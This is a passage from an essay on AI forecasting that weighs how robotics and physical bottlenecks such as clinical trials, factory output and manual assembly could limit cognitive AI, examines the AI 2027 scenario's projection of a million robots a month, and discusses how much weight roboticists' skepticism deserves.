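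Slow progress in robotics could also hold back cognitive AI if training in the physical world would suddenly improve AI's general abilities, including at non-physical tasks, a possibility that Alt and colleagues raise. But AI's results in mathematics show that it can get very far without such training, so this possibility is at most a reason to expect an extra gain later.

### How physical work could limit cognitive AI

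A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still has to be tested in patients. If a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test, using AI to cut discovery to six months reduces the total from 12 years to 7.5, and further improvement in discovery can save at most another six months. AI could also raise the share of drugs that pass their trials, so the number of new drugs might grow much more than one would expect from the time saved.

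Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, because they ignore clinical trials. They also criticise people who cite the trials as an obstacle without considering whether they could be changed. They ask whether regulators could change how drugs are tested, for instance by accepting more evidence from computer simulations. The delay is therefore partly a matter of policy, of which roboticists have no special knowledge.

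Roboticists' expertise matters more for judging how much the need for physical labor limits cognitive AI. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) observes that if people vanished from any major sector of the economy, its output would fall to zero. Farms have powerful machines, for example, but none would plant and harvest by themselves. She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines could just barely keep a sector going without people. Cognitive AI might reach adequacy in software without robots, but it can't in farming, construction or robot manufacturing.

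*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) estimates which occupations, industries and places physical AI could affect if it learned to generalise across tasks, objects and surroundings. The estimate is explicitly an upper bound and gives no dates. To predict when these jobs will change, an economist has to combine it with a forecast of how fast robots will improve, so any error in that forecast carries over to the prediction.

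### The forecast of a million robots a month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario that relies on fast robot production. In it, AI automates programming and then AI research, which leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2028 superintelligent AIs design new robots, including humanoids, vehicles and factory equipment. Companies convert car factories to build them, and production rises towards a million a month. Governments set up special economic zones to avoid the usual red tape. When the scenario was published, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

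The software part of the scenario has held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and their preliminary update in July put it at about 75%. At 65%, AI would go from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expect slower growth in computing power to delay this. Todd thinks the scenario is one of the most accurate forecasts. But these measures track cognitive AI, so they don't show whether the robots would follow.

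Companies shipped roughly 3,700 humanoids a month in the first half of 2026, and a million a month would be about 270 times as many. IDC's figures imply that shipments grew more than fivefold in a year. At that rate, they would reach a million a month in a little over three years, in the second half of 2029. Converting car factories could increase production faster, and the scenario's million includes simpler machines than humanoids. That production rate is therefore less implausible than it sounds, but reaching it depends on someone having designed a robot worth making in such numbers.

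The design matters even more if robots are supposed to build robots. Newman describes a widespread belief in San Francisco that humanoids will build more humanoids and cause explosive economic growth. If robots do a share *a* of the labor needed to make a robot, each human worker can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as many robots as before.

| Share of the labor that robots do | Robots made per human worker |
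|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as many |
| 90% | 10 times as many |
| 99% | 100 times as many |
| 100% | No limit from human labor |

As long as some tasks need people, the number of workers limits production. Increasing production tenfold or a hundredfold would still transform the industry, but self-reinforcing growth requires robots to do nearly everything, including mining, repairs and the most intricate assembly. The last few percent of the labor to be automated probably consists largely of tasks like the manual assembly of Tesla's Optimus hands, where skeptical roboticists have the most relevant experience.

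Production also determines how soon robots could affect employment. In *Laborers and Movers*, a forecaster on the prediction platform Metaculus pointed out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. If each robot replaced two workers, it would take 3.5 million, which is about 80 years of humanoid production at the pace of early 2026, or three and a half months at a million a month. Someone who accepts the million-a-month scenario and someone who extrapolates from current factories can agree completely about what robots can do and still disagree by decades about when they will replace workers.

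Kapoor and colleagues make an objection that doesn't depend on dexterity. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so limit how fast that transformation happens. They cite resistance to self-driving cars. On this view, a million robots a month would still need customers, safety rules and somewhere to work.

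The objection is strong for hospitals and homes. It is weaker for the special zones in the scenario, since a government that feared losing a race could waive many of its own rules. Even then, robots' tendons would wear out and endurance tests would take just as long. The two kinds of skepticism therefore apply to different cases, and the scenario's robot boom has to overcome both. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Ho (2026) urges people to think harder about what enormous construction projects would require, a question roboticists could help answer.

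### How much weight to give a roboticist's view

An expert's skepticism is evidence of slow progress only if the expert would be less likely to be skeptical if progress were about to be fast. Suppose someone thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, then learns that an experienced roboticist expects slow progress. If the roboticist would be just as likely to expect slow progress in either case, that person should still think the two are equally likely.

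| Subject | Chance of a skeptical view if progress will be slow | Chance if progress will be fast | New probability of slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 90% | 30% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% |
| Mathematics and programming | 90% | 80% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53% |

The percentages are invented, but the reason they differ is real. Roboticists see evidence about robots that outsiders don't. If their doubts about language models also come from their experience with robots, they would have those doubts whether or not language models were about to improve.

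Roboticists deserve the most weight on whether a particular robot is close to being a product and what still stands in its way. Their forecasts of when household robots will arrive deserve a good deal of weight but not deference, especially if they haven't worked with recent learning methods. Manufacturers and economists know as much as roboticists do about how fast factories can expand and whether customers will pay.

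A roboticist's view of what cognitive AI will be able to do deserves little more weight than that of any other technically educated person. Recent trends and the forecasters who have been right so far are better guides. Roboticists who have put products into workplaces know something useful about how slowly customers change their habits, but people who have sold software to hospitals and banks know more about how office workers change theirs.

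Forecasts of explosive growth require expertise in both AI and robotics. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to build a robot economy in a year or two should ask AI researchers about the superintelligence and roboticists about which jobs in a robot factory still need human hands.
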